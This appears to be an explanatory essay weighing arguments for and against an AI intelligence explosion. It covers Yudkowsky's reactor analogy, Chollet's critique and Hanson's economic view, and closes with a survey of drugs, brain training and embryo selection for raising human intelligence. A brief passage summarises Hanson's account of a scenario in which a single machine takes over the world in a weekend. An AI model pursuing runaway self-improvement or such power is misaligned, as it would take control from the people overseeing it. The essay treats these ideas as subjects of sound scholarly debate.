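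Yudkowsky says Moore's Law describes what engineers achieved while their brains ran at a constant speed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so he thinks it is physically possible for a mind to think a million times as fast as a human. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and all the thinking a person could do between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing in about 21 hours. He thinks it would be strange to predict that a team of such engineers would still need two years to double the number of transistors on a chip.

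They might well need longer than a millionth of two years, since they would have to wait for experiments and factories. But the example still shows that the old rate is not an upper limit. Anyone who extrapolates from the growth of human civilisation to that of a self-redesigning mind assumes that the machinery makes no difference.

Lucas's lesson also limits what Yudkowsky can conclude. If old trends become unreliable when the process that produced them changes, we can't use them to predict how much faster the new growth would be. A better mind might speed up progress a thousandfold or by 10 percent.

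### The comparison with a nuclear reactor

Yudkowsky describes the possible outcomes using a number from nuclear physics. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first artificial chain reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite on a rackets court at the University of Chicago. In such a pile, a neutron can split a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons. The *multiplication factor*, *k*, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next round.

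The team began with *k* below 1. Each time they pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out by six inches, the neutron level rose and then settled. The level it settles at follows the same formula as the Dickens–Flynn model of IQ, in which a push is multiplied by 1/(1 − *k*). At 3:25 p.m., Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would not settle. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold, and then they shut the pile down.

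At that point *k* was only 1.0006. Yudkowsky's post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) uses the pile to show that a process can repeat the same step and yet change its behaviour abruptly. When *k* is 0.9994, one neutron leads to about 1,670 in all before the chain dies out, but at 1.0006 the chain keeps growing until something else limits it.

Yudkowsky distinguishes three cases for minds that invest in their own improvement, and names them after kinds of fire.

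If *k* is below 1, the result is a *fizzle*. Suppose mental work *w* improves a mind only by the natural logarithm of *w*. With a *w* of 1,000, the first return is 6.908. When the mind adds that to its effort and tries again, the return is 6.915, and the third return is larger by less than 0.0001. People might then build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but a million copies of it would achieve only slightly more than a single copy.

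A *k* slightly above 1 gives *combustion*. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for a long time because people keep reinvesting what they produce. In this scenario, AI systems would gradually take over more of the work, and growth would speed up at a pace people could react to. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.

An *explosion* requires a *k* far above 1 and short rounds. An AI would rewrite its own software or acquire more existing computers, then use that improvement to make the next one without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

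He stresses that the comparison is not an argument, since uranium is not intelligent. The comparison is also incomplete. *Why AI may not foom*, a critical post, argues that the reactor model offers little insight into how long an AI would need to improve itself. The physics supports this criticism. The reaction in Fermi's pile grew slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, and without them *k* would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the reaction rate would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

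The missing number is what Ord calls the generation time, the length of each round. With a *k* of 2, a process grows about 4,000-fold in a year if each round takes a month, but takes 120 years to grow that much if each round takes ten years. Yudkowsky knew that timing mattered, which is why he specified a reaction driven by immediate neutrons. But we could not tell from *k* alone whether to expect an explosion within a human lifetime.

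### Whether a better designer makes a better design

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers named the missing step in Good's argument the *proportionality thesis*. His later wording, which Yudkowsky quotes, is that among systems of a certain class, an increase of *δ* in intelligence yields an increase of *δ* in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

Suppose people have an intelligence of 100 on some scale and the best machine they can design has 110. If the thesis is true, each extra point in the designer adds one point to the best machine it can design, so this machine could design one with 120. But the thesis could be off by some factor, and each extra point might add only half a point, or one and a half.

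| Points added to the design by each extra point in the designer | First machine | Second | Third | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 115 | 117.5 | 120 |
| 1 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 200 |
| 1.5 | 110 | 125 | 147.5 | 1,233 |

The factor in the left-hand column plays the same role as *k*. In the top row, the machines never get past 120, even though each is better than its designer. Good's argument is sound up to the first machine in all three rows, but what happens after that depends entirely on the factor, which he did not discuss.

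If the thesis is exactly true, the middle row applies and each machine is 10 points better than the last. That is steady progress, and it becomes an explosion only if the rounds get shorter or if 10 points are worth more at the top of the scale than at the bottom. Nobody has a scale on which we could check this. IQ can't serve as one because it only measures where a person stands relative to other people.

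### What the evolution of the human brain suggests

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns comes from the fossil record. *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a brain not much bigger than a chimpanzee's, lived in Africa about four million years ago. *Homo erectus* appeared about two million years ago and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000 years ago. If each improvement to the brain had been ten times as hard as the one before, the step from *erectus* to *sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *erectus*, but it took about as long.

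He draws a second inference from brain size. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allowed it to do the same work with 19 percent. If extra thinking had been worth little to our ancestors, such mutations would have led to smaller brains, with the spare energy used for something else. Instead, their brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so improvements in wiring must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox. More efficient lamps, for example, can raise total spending on lighting because light has become a better buy.

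Natural selection is also a poor designer. It can't look ahead, and by Yudkowsky's figures a mutation with an advantage of 3 percent needs 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. A programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of parts in a day. If such a slow process got good results by pushing steadily from outside, he argues, a mind that did the pushing itself would push harder as it improved. In the simplest version, intelligence *I* grows under selection at a constant rate *c*,

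d*I*/d*t* = *c*

but a mind that improves itself grows in proportion to its own intelligence:

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*

The first equation gives linear growth and the second exponential growth. If returns were rising rather than constant, growth would be faster than exponential.

The fossil dates are weaker evidence than they seem because they show how long each step took, but not how strong selection was. Yudkowsky himself calls the comparison incredibly oversimplified and thinks selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period. If selection was twice as strong during the later step, equal progress per million years would mean half as much progress for the same amount of selection, so returns would be diminishing.

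Selection also favors having more surviving children, which isn't the same as being more intelligent. Von Neumann, for all his intelligence, had one child. The growth of the brain therefore shows that thinking helped our ancestors reproduce, but we can't infer from it how much improvement a designer who simply wants a better mind would get for a given effort. An improvement may also be much easier or harder to engineer than to evolve.

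A more serious possibility is that most of the human advantage over chimpanzees was a one-time gain. People landed on the Moon because billions could talk, write and build on what others had learned. If a small change in the brain made this cumulative culture possible, that change could have had enormous effects even if later changes would not. Henrich's model of craft skills has a similar threshold, at which losing slightly less skill in copying makes skills improve over time instead of declining.

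Yudkowsky replies that people may have only just crossed the threshold, since they can't copy a complete skill from one person to another as machines might. But the first crossing could have brought most of the benefit. He also thinks it implausible that such a young species has already passed every important threshold, and that seems right. This is a reason to expect some further large gains, but a runaway process needs them to come in a quick, unbroken series, and his argument gives no reason to expect that.

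### Survivors looking back

The hominid record is also biased, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study their history. We would find that intelligence had evolved on Earth even if the odds against it had been a trillion to one.

Such a history can look easier than it was. Suppose two rare mutations both had to happen within five million years, and that one normally takes a hundred million years and the other ten billion. On the few planets where both happened in time, each would have taken about a third of the five million years on average, even though one is a hundred times as hard as the other. Evenly spaced steps are therefore poor evidence that the steps were equally easy.

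However, human intelligence could have taken longer than five million years to evolve. Life has existed on Earth for more than three billion years and probably has hundreds of millions left. If intelligence had depended on several very unlikely steps, they should be spread over that whole span, and we would not expect to find two of them in the last four million years. One of Yudkowsky's readers made a similar point in the discussion of the 2008 post, arguing that this kind of luck should have sped up our entire evolutionary history, not only the most recent part. The bias also matters less if brains improved through many small mutations under steady selection, because that process depends less on luck. The bias may explain why humans exist at all, but it doesn't explain well why the last few steps came so close together.

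### The objection from diminishing returns

Even if past improvements came easily, the next ones may not. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* argues that a more intelligent system takes more computation to improve and may be further from the next important discovery. An AI might then do better to pursue its goals with the intelligence it already has.

Chess seems to support this. When an unchanged program runs on faster computers, its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, rises only linearly as computing power grows exponentially. But programs have improved too. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997 with a rating of around 2,700, with Deep Rybka 3, which reached 3,202 on about a fifth of the computing power. Most of the gain came from better methods, which a self-improving AI would look for.

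Whether returns in chess diminish also depends on the scale. Ord points out that an Elo rating is a logarithm of the odds of winning. A lead of 500 points means odds of about 18 to 1, and another 500 points raises them to more than 300 to 1. Linear progress in rating is therefore exponential progress in odds, and we can't determine from chess which of these to call "intelligence". Anyone who claims that the returns on intelligence do or don't diminish has to specify what they are measuring.

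Yudkowsky also replies more generally that we know of no reason why improving minds should suddenly become much harder just above the human level. People think slowly and make elementary mistakes, and most cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, so minds could probably be much better than ours. He adds that if the difficulty rose along any smooth curve that would prevent an intelligence explosion, human engineers could not have improved computers exponentially, as they have.

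This argument works for chips but not in general. On Bloom and colleagues' estimates for chips, minds that improved in step with their technology would pass the threshold for accelerating growth. On the published paper's estimates for the whole American economy, minds would need to become between eight and nine times as good with each doubling of knowledge. Yet that economy grew roughly exponentially, because the number of people doing research kept rising. So at least one smooth curve fits human history and still prevents an explosion.

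Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though the number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years. He suspects that the way people organise science dilutes each scientist's contribution about as fast as new scientists join. He says a less cynical explanation is that later science is harder. An AI might escape the problems of human organisation but not the growing difficulty of science, so his argument is much stronger if institutions are to blame.

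### Does it have to stall or explode?

Yudkowsky has also long argued that self-improvement has few possible outcomes between failure and runaway success. In a 1998 mailing-list post, he wrote that each added bit of intelligence either makes the machine efficient enough to keep improving itself or does not. In the 2008 post, he said that a process that improves itself should either level off or grow explosively, and that a gradual rise would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. His example of leveling off is EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It could revise its own rules of thumb, including its rules for finding rules, and made some real improvements before it stalled.

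The claim is true of a reactor, where *k* stays the same from one round to the next, but false for the growth equation behind most recent models. In that equation, a system's ability, *A*, grows at a rate proportional to *A*^*r*. The system keeps improving forever without a runaway for every *r* between 0 and 1, which is a wide range of diminishing returns. If *r* is one half, for example, ability eventually grows in proportion to the square of the elapsed time.

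When a reader suggested that negative feedback might hold back an AI's growth, Yudkowsky asked for an example other than a law of diminishing returns, and said that history had nearly ruled out any such law. He thought bureaucracy held back human economies but wouldn't hold back an AI. The economic estimates do not support his claim about history. He may still be right that some systems would suddenly tip into runaway improvement, since a single discovery could lead to many others. But the existence of a feedback loop isn't enough to show this, and he would need evidence about those discoveries.

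### Slow evolution since farming

Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that any human evolution over the past ten thousand years was far smaller in scale than a new brain design. Ancient DNA from West Eurasia is consistent with that, but it casts doubt on calling brains "constant", because the genetic score for intelligence rose during part of recorded history.

The argument can still hold despite this, because it depends on people having been unable to reinvest their gains in learning machinery. Nobody in the Bronze Age was trying to breed better learners, or could have checked the results. Selection acted over generations, so even if average IQ rose by 20 points over recorded history, as in the earlier illustration, nobody would have lived to see a gain of more than about a third of a point.

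There was still some loop, however. Farming and cities were products of human thought, and they changed which genes spread. One reader told Yudkowsky that brains had always helped to make new brains, because people choose their partners partly for their minds. Yudkowsky replied that no one chooses a partner by foreseeing which slight mutation will open the way to a useful one later. That is a good reason to think the loop was weak, but a loop can exist without foresight, as the chain reaction in Fermi's pile did.

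He treats another case, made by the economic historian Gregory Clark in 2007, as a small caveat. Clark argued that successful English merchants and shopkeepers had more children, and that genes for conscientiousness may therefore have spread before the Industrial Revolution. The flat West Eurasian intelligence score of the past 2,000 years is weak evidence about conscientiousness, which is a different trait.

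If the genetic changes did make people better at learning, and this helped to speed up invention, Yudkowsky's first premise would be false. But a small, undirected improvement in people's ability to learn would then have had a visible effect on a whole civilisation, which would be evidence for the high returns his conclusion requires. If the changes did not improve the mind, his first premise stands, but recorded history then contains no example of the effects of a better brain.

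## The reply that humanity has been improving itself all along

In his 2008 post on recursive self-improvement, Yudkowsky complained that people kept telling him it was nothing new because humanity was already doing it. Several of them answered in the comments. One wrote that people think with brains soaked in culture and aided by machinery. On this view, the thinker is a person together with her language, tools and institutions, and anyone who looks only at neurons will miss most of what has changed since people began to write. Another example in the comments was the computer industry, where engineers use each generation of machines to design the next, and the machines do more of the work each time.

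In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Tim Tyler, one of the commenters, defines intelligence as skill at turning sensory input into actions that achieve goals with limited resources. He defines an explosion as exponential growth caused by a chain reaction. By these definitions, a civilisation that keeps getting exponentially better at achieving its goals is having an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky could agree without changing his argument, because Tyler's definition covers collective capability and Yudkowsky is talking about learning machinery.

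The commenters disagreed about whether the future would resemble the past. One thought the loop would run much faster once humans dropped out of it, which is close to Yudkowsky's own view. Another said that a civilisation rewrites itself much as a self-improving AI would, except that each round takes a long time and the rounds don't get shorter. He imagined a tribesman trying to predict civilisation, who might think that culture was a way to take land from other tribes and that good government would solve every problem. But culture acquired new purposes, and people's problems became more complicated as their ability to handle them grew. An AI might likewise use most of its gains for something other than becoming more intelligent. That seems less likely if its developers have set it to work on AI research.

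### Which comparisons to trust

Any prediction about a new thing has to ignore most of its details. Depending on which details we ignore, a self-improving AI can look unprecedented or like one more case of growth that opens up new ways to grow. Robin Hanson thinks we should prefer the categories that have already helped researchers explain growth, and that most of these come from economics.

In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson grants that an AI able to redesign its own mind would be a new factor, but argues that a new factor is unlikely to cause another jump in growth unless there is some reason to think it unusual. Dozens of factors have come and gone over the past few million years, and growth sped up greatly and stayed faster only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. If there were 50 such factors, for example, a new one would have about a 6 percent chance of causing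 such a jump.

Hanson also thinks that all three jumps came mainly from better ways to share innovations, and that each spread its gains more equally than the last. This pattern suggests that if AI causes a fourth jump, many AI systems and their owners will grow together. The pattern counts against the scenario he attributes to Yudkowsky, in which a cheap machine in a basement becomes able to take over the world in a weekend. So he and Yudkowsky disagree more about who would grow than about whether growth could become very fast.

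Yudkowsky calls arguments over the right precedent "reference class tennis", because everyone can offer a different one. In the 2008 comments, he added that we can't use an abstraction to judge whether the new feedback loop matters if it is too coarse to describe the loop. He compared relying on such an abstraction to applying the ordinary gas laws to a gas that has collapsed into a black hole.

Hanson is right that people can easily invent categories that favour their conclusion. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) makes the related complaint that the hypothesis depends on growth assumptions its defenders have not supported well enough. But economists tested their categories on a world in which nobody could redesign a mind. Lucas's warning about old patterns therefore applies to those categories, and they give us only a rough starting estimate.

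### Chollet's essay

François Chollet, who created the popular neural-network toolkit Keras, published the best-known version of the reply, "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", on 27 November 2017. Nine days later, Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

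Chollet argues that intelligence depends on its situation. An octopus's intelligence is suited to being an octopus, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company do not learn to speak. A gifted person 10,000 years ago probably knew a single language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read, so she had little to use her gifts on. Chollet concludes that a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve little more, just as speeding up the conveyor belt alone doesn't raise a factory's output. If a better brain were enough, he says, people with exceptionally high IQs would already have exceptional power over the world.

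He adds that people have long used existing tools to design new ones, which is already a self-improving loop. In his view, brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI, so improving them would be one more step in that process.

Chollet thinks that process has been steady. Physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, he argues, although the resources put into science grew exponentially. He attributes this to bottlenecks: scientists need longer training as knowledge grows, each one covers a narrower field, and larger systems are harder to coordinate. He therefore expects AI to keep improving at a roughly linear pace, as one part of a civilisation that improves its tools. He doesn't think a single AI could design one more intelligent than itself, and he thinks the same is true of a single person.

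### Yudkowsky's answer

Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replied that the world does not set us every possible problem, because it contains regularities. He illustrated this with coins. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias and has come up heads *M* times and tails *N* times. A rule named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives

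probability of heads next = (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives a 5/6 chance of heads. A program that always answers 73 percent is perfect for a coin that lands heads 73 percent of the time and bad for most others. Laplace's rule does almost as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it works on the others too. But if the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person soon spots the pattern and predicts every flip.

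A person is therefore a more general predictor than Laplace's rule, and the rule is more general than the fixed answer, although none of them beats chance over all conceivable sequences. Yudkowsky is right that the theorem puts no practical limit on how general a mind can be. Chollet's other evidence, that AI systems were "hyper specialized" in tasks such as Go, is out of date. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists some recent results. AI systems have proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them, and helped translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

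Yudkowsky argues that human children have always had other people around them, so evolution could let part of the brain's development depend on them. This shows that a mind needs some experience, but not that it needs a lot or must gather it slowly. A Go master learns from stronger players and a huge store of past games. The program AlphaGo Zero, like civilisation, had no outside teacher. It started with only the rules, played against itself for three days and became far better than any human.

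AlphaGo Zero's three days of learning are a good answer to the claim that only a long collective process can produce great ability. But it did not redesign its own learning rules in that time, so it is an example of fast learning by a fixed method. It could also easily find out after every game whether it had played well, whereas a scientist often has to wait for an experiment.

Yudkowsky rejects the argument from high IQs because all people have nearly the same kind of brain. Suppose a complex new ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in 1,000 would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the genes strongly. Complex machinery therefore has to be almost universal in a species, and even John von Neumann could have had little of it that other people lack. The range of human ability doesn't show what a different design could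 do, just as studying the cleverest chimpanzees would not have let anyone predict the Moon landings.

He also mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with the help of four strong players. It is only one game, but it suggests that having more people can't always make up for lower individual ability.

Both men overstate their case about the pace of progress. Yudkowsky says that a graph of world economic output is enough to refute the idea that progress is linear. Yet he broadly agrees that science has not sped up recently, and blames bureaucracy. Output can grow exponentially while science advances linearly, and Chollet was counting something like discoveries rather than output. If scientists make ten discoveries a decade and each raises output by 2 percent, the total number of discoveries grows linearly while output grows exponentially,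 by 22 percent a decade.

Chollet's own evidence also counts somewhat against him. If science needed exponentially growing resources to advance at a steady pace, it would presumably have slowed without them. Researchers were among those resources, so brainpower may well have been a bottleneck, though perhaps not the main one, since spending on equipment also grew.

### Power from tools

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor try to avoid the word "intelligence". They think it has no clear meaning in comparisons between species, and they focus instead on power, the ability to change one's environment. Ancestral and modern humans differ little in their biology, so the difference in their power must come from knowledge and tools. By this measure, we are already "superintelligent"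 compared with people who had no technology. They see AI as another tool that adds to human power.

Proponents of this reply conclude that biology does not limit human ability. This doesn't follow from the premise that human brains have stayed the same, because unchanged brains may have held back both our ancestors and us, just as identical heavy boots would slow every runner in a race.

Narayanan and Kapoor make some testable predictions. They think there are few real-world tasks at which AI can far outperform people, as it does in chess, where speed of calculation matters so much. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading someone to act against their own interests, because they think people already perform almost as well in these areas as chance allows.

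Their broader claim, that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people who have its help, is harder to test. A person with an AI can always copy its answer, so the pair never has to do worse than the AI alone, however capable it becomes. They acknowledge that in chess the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. The comparison doesn't show whether the person still contributes anything, which is what someone worried about losing control would want to know.

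If AI systems become able to improve AI methods, Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to increase gradually rather than take off at a single moment, though they allow that unbounded acceleration may be possible. Even then, they argue, the economic effects would be slow, because people have to invent uses for a technology, adopt it and learn from the results. This took decades with electricity, computers and the internet. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a 2026 essay, takes a middle position. It describes a world in which AI improves itself exponentially while most of the public hardly notices, and treats this as the pessimistic case for automated AI research.

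Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, expects hardware and energy to be the bottleneck instead. A million times as many agents writing software would soon run short of both, so intelligence can explode only if the whole economy can. World economic growth fell from an average of more than 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent in the 2010s, even though computers were already better than people at arithmetic and did more and more of the calculation in science and industry. That is some evidence against the idea that cheap mental work always speeds up growth. But until recently computers took over only parts of research, and the people who did the rest still limited how fast it went.

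### Earlier explosions as social

Evans and colleagues, who used the example of the Sumerian scribe, go further than Narayanan and Kapoor. In their view, every earlier intelligence explosion created a new social unit rather than upgrading the individual brain. Language made cumulative culture possible, and writing, law and bureaucracy then let groups coordinate for longer than any member's lifetime.

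This fits recorded history well, but not what came before it. Evans and colleagues begin with primates, whose intelligence, they say, grew with the size of their social groups. The usual evidence is that primates in larger groups have larger brains for their body size, especially in the outer layer. So social life may have driven the change, but the brain changed too. If we look only at the period after the modern brain appeared, we are bound to find that progress came from something other than changes in the brain.

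Their evidence from AI concerns reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The team found that two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, produce something like a debate, raising questions and checking claims from different points of view. When researchers strengthened this pattern, the models became more accurate on hard problems. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made the pattern more common. These results are good evidence that argument helps reasoning. But the debate takes place inside one model, so they also suggest that a single machine can gain some of the benefits of a society.

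Evans and colleagues predict billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions, with intelligence "growing like a city" instead of a single mind pulling ahead. Agents could copy themselves to work on parts of a problem and then combine the results. This change would be enormous and could be fast. The prediction differs from Yudkowsky's mainly in that intelligence would be spread across many minds, so people would have to build courts, markets and other institutions for the agents instead of trying to control one machine.

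### Three kinds of self-improvement

Genewein and colleagues avoid choosing between brains and culture by dividing self-improvement into three mechanisms, each with a counterpart in human evolution.

| Mechanism | In people | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Genes that shape the brain | Program code, training methods and chip designs |
| Cultural | Books, tools and scientific results | Software, proofs and generated text that other systems can use or learn from |
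| Cooperative | Division of labour | Specialised agents whose savings pay for more agents |

The genetic mechanism determines how well a system could learn from ideal data, and the cultural one supplies what it actually learns. Cooperation is separate from both because knowledge alone is not enough. Even with every physics book he needed, Einstein might not have found general relativity if he had spent his days growing food.

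The genetic mechanism has been slow in people, so most of our recent improvement has come from culture and cooperation. AI systems can change their code quickly and in detail, so Genewein and colleagues infer that the genetic mechanism could matter much more for AI than it has for humans since *Homo sapiens* appeared. This is also Yudkowsky's central point, but Genewein and colleagues count culture as real self-improvement too.

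They do not conclude that an intelligence explosion will follow. Improvement could stop if systems can't judge their own changes reliably, or slow because each step needs larger experiments and new chips. It is also unclear how much AI will gain from cooperation. Groups of AI agents today mostly save time by working in parallel, and their specialisation is often superficial, since many are copies of one general model with different instructions.

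### What one unchanged learner can do

Some people draw the opposite lesson from the fixed-brain premise. They argue that if the same learning machinery took people from stone tools to space travel, then one good set of learning rules can achieve a great deal without anyone improving it. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats the brain as a single general learning system. People learn to read, fly aeroplanes and write software, none of which their ancestors evolved to do. They can also create culture that nobody taught them, as when deaf children in Nicaragua who had no shared language invented a sign language with its own grammar.

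If this is right, an AI might not need to redesign itself to change the world. Its learning rules could be about as good as ours, but it could run faster and pass what it learned directly to its copies. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power available for AI, adjusted for more efficient programs, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for ten years, people could run about ten billion copies of an AI for every one they can run now, which is more than the number of people alive today.

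Human progress took a great deal of thinking, however. By rough population estimates, people have lived a combined total of about 1.3 trillion years since writing began. A million AI systems that each thought a thousand times as fast as a person would need 1,300 years to match that. At a million times human speed, they would need a little over a year. They could also build on what people had already written. But people also made sea voyages, grew crops and ran experiments, and thinking faster does not replace all of that.

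### The disagreement that remains

In *Predicting Long-Term Technological Change*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly disagree about the history and future of technological change, not about the technology itself. They call these disagreements subjective and philosophical. That is true of the question of whether humanity has already had an intelligence explosion, which depends on whether "intelligence" means collective capability or learning machinery. Agreeing on a definition would still leave open the factual question of how much faster discoveries would come if minds improved while their number, tools and laboratories stayed the same.

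In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times as fast but who had only ordinary computers, and guessed that progress might become 50 times as fast. If every doubling of brain speed had the same effect, each doubling would make progress about 48 percent faster. He also guessed that making only the computers 1,000 times as fast would make progress at most five times as fast, or about 17 percent faster per doubling. If brains were never a significant bottleneck, as Chollet claimed, the effect of faster brains would be near zero.

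These are guesses about speed, and a better way of learning might help more or less than a faster one. Even a large effect would lead to runaway growth only if the discoveries improved minds enough in turn. If the effect is close to zero, runaway growth is impossible, however much an AI can change its own code.

Chimpanzees raised in human homes are the nearest thing to a natural experiment. They have had much the same surroundings as a child but different learning machinery. Some have learned signs, but none has learned to read a book or hold an ordinary conversation. So the effect of learning machinery can't be near zero over the whole range from chimpanzee to human. It could still be small above the human level, if cumulative culture was a one-time gain.

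## Raising the intelligence of individual people

Improving some human minds is one way to learn how much discovery would speed up if minds were better. *Intelligence amplification* means using biology, education or technology to raise human mental performance. Schools have done it for centuries, but since the 1960s some people have hoped for much more from computers, drugs, mental exercises and implants. More recently, companies have begun helping parents choose embryos by predicted IQ.

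### Engelbart's tools for thinking

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, thought computers could make people much better at solving hard problems. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force, he argued that a person's effectiveness depends on a system of language, tools, methods and training. To show how much a tool can matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and wrote with it. He then asked how civilisation would have developed if people with brains as powerful as ours had never had a pencil that was easier to use.

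His plan relied on what he called bootstrapping. The researchers who built the new tools would be the first to use them, so each improvement would help them make the next. In 1968 his team demonstrated a computer with a mouse, linked documents and a shared screen that two people could work on from different places.

Forty years later, Robin Hanson used Engelbart as a test case in his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson had imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools were so good at making better tools that it overtook the rest of the economy. Engelbart had much the same plan and built many of the tools, but his group did not overtake any others.

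Yudkowsky answered in the post "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", which appears in the debate volume by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues. He argued that the mouse made people more productive but did little to speed up the invention of further improvements. A better screen doesn't change the brain's own circuits, which do most of the thinking. If the new tools made the team 10 percent better at inventing tools, and each gain led to a further gain a tenth as large, the total gain would level off at about 11 percent.

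One reader objected that the computer industry as a whole had carried out Engelbart's programme, since nobody could lay out two billion transistors on a chip without existing computers. But the benefits went to everyone who bought a computer, rather than to one group that pulled ahead.

### Drugs, training and implants

Stimulants have small effects on healthy people. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts et al., 2020) combined the results of trials of three drugs. A dose of methylphenidate, the drug in Ritalin, improved performance on mental tests by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and modafinil improved it by 0.12. The paper found no overall benefit from amphetamine. Most of the tests measured narrow skills such as attention and recall, so we can't convert these figures into IQ points.

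The drugs may also make people try harder without thinking better. Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 adults puzzles in which the goal was to pack the most valuable combination of items without exceeding a weight limit. On the drugs, people spent longer and made more moves, but the combinations they chose were worth less.

Brain training mostly improves performance on the training exercises. Owen and colleagues (2010) had 11,430 people practise mental tasks online for six weeks. The participants improved at those tasks but not at others, even closely related ones. Au and colleagues (2015) pooled 20 studies of a demanding memory exercise and did find a gain of 0.24 standard deviations in fluid ability, or 3.6 IQ points. But Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) examined 145 comparisons and found no convincing gain in studies where the control group had also done some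 kind of training. People who expect to improve may simply try harder on the second test, which could explain the gains in other studies.

Brain–computer interfaces have so far helped people recover lost abilities. Willett and colleagues (2023) implanted electrodes in a woman who could no longer speak clearly, and a computer turned her attempts at speech into text at 62 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, and even faster output would do little for someone who can already talk and type faster than she can come up with good ideas. Hampson and colleagues (2018) stimulated the brains of epilepsy patients with patterns recorded when their memory was working well, and their memory scores rose by about a third. Such stimulation might eventually help healthy people too, but patients with damaged memories have more room to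 improve.

### Choosing the best of several embryos

All these methods work on a brain that has already grown, and parents can't pass the benefits on through their genes. Embryo selection instead affects the learning machinery a child inherits. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and usually transfer one embryo to the womb. A laboratory can read the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and calculate polygenic scores, like those geneticists have computed for ancient skeletons.

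According to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay whose author discloses conflicts of interest, in 2021 the company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby selected this way. The company offered only health predictions. In 2025 two startups, Nucleus and then Herasight, began to offer IQ predictions.

The expected gain in IQ points, compared with picking an embryo at random, is

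gain = *e* × *s* × *a* × 15

Here *e* is how far the best of several random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The spread of scores among siblings, *s*, is about 0.71 of that in the population, because only half of the variance lies within families. The accuracy, *a*, is how many standard deviations of IQ go with one standard deviation of the score when we compare siblings. The gain for ten embryos is therefore about 16.3 × *a* IQ points, so it depends almost entirely on the accuracy.

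In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) assumed that the score captured every inherited influence on intelligence. If heritability is one half, this assumption makes *a* 0.71, and the best of ten embryos gains 11.5 points. Even so, they expected the effects on society over the next 50 years to be significant but probably not drastic.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used a real score that explained 4.3 percent of the variation in IQ, which makes *a* about 0.21 and the gain 3.4 points. Their simulations of embryos from real people's genomes gave gains of about 3 points from ten embryos and 2.5 from five, the typical number in one IVF cycle.

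The companies now claim about twice as much. Nucleus introduced new models in September 2026, and Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that Nucleus's intelligence model explained about 19 percent of the variation within families. The company's figure of 14.3 points is the gap between the highest and lowest scores among ten embryos. The expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo over an average one is half that, about 7.2 points. Herasight advertised a gain of 6 to 9 points, depending on the number of embryos.

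| Score | Accuracy *a* | Gain from 5 embryos | Gain from 10 embryos |
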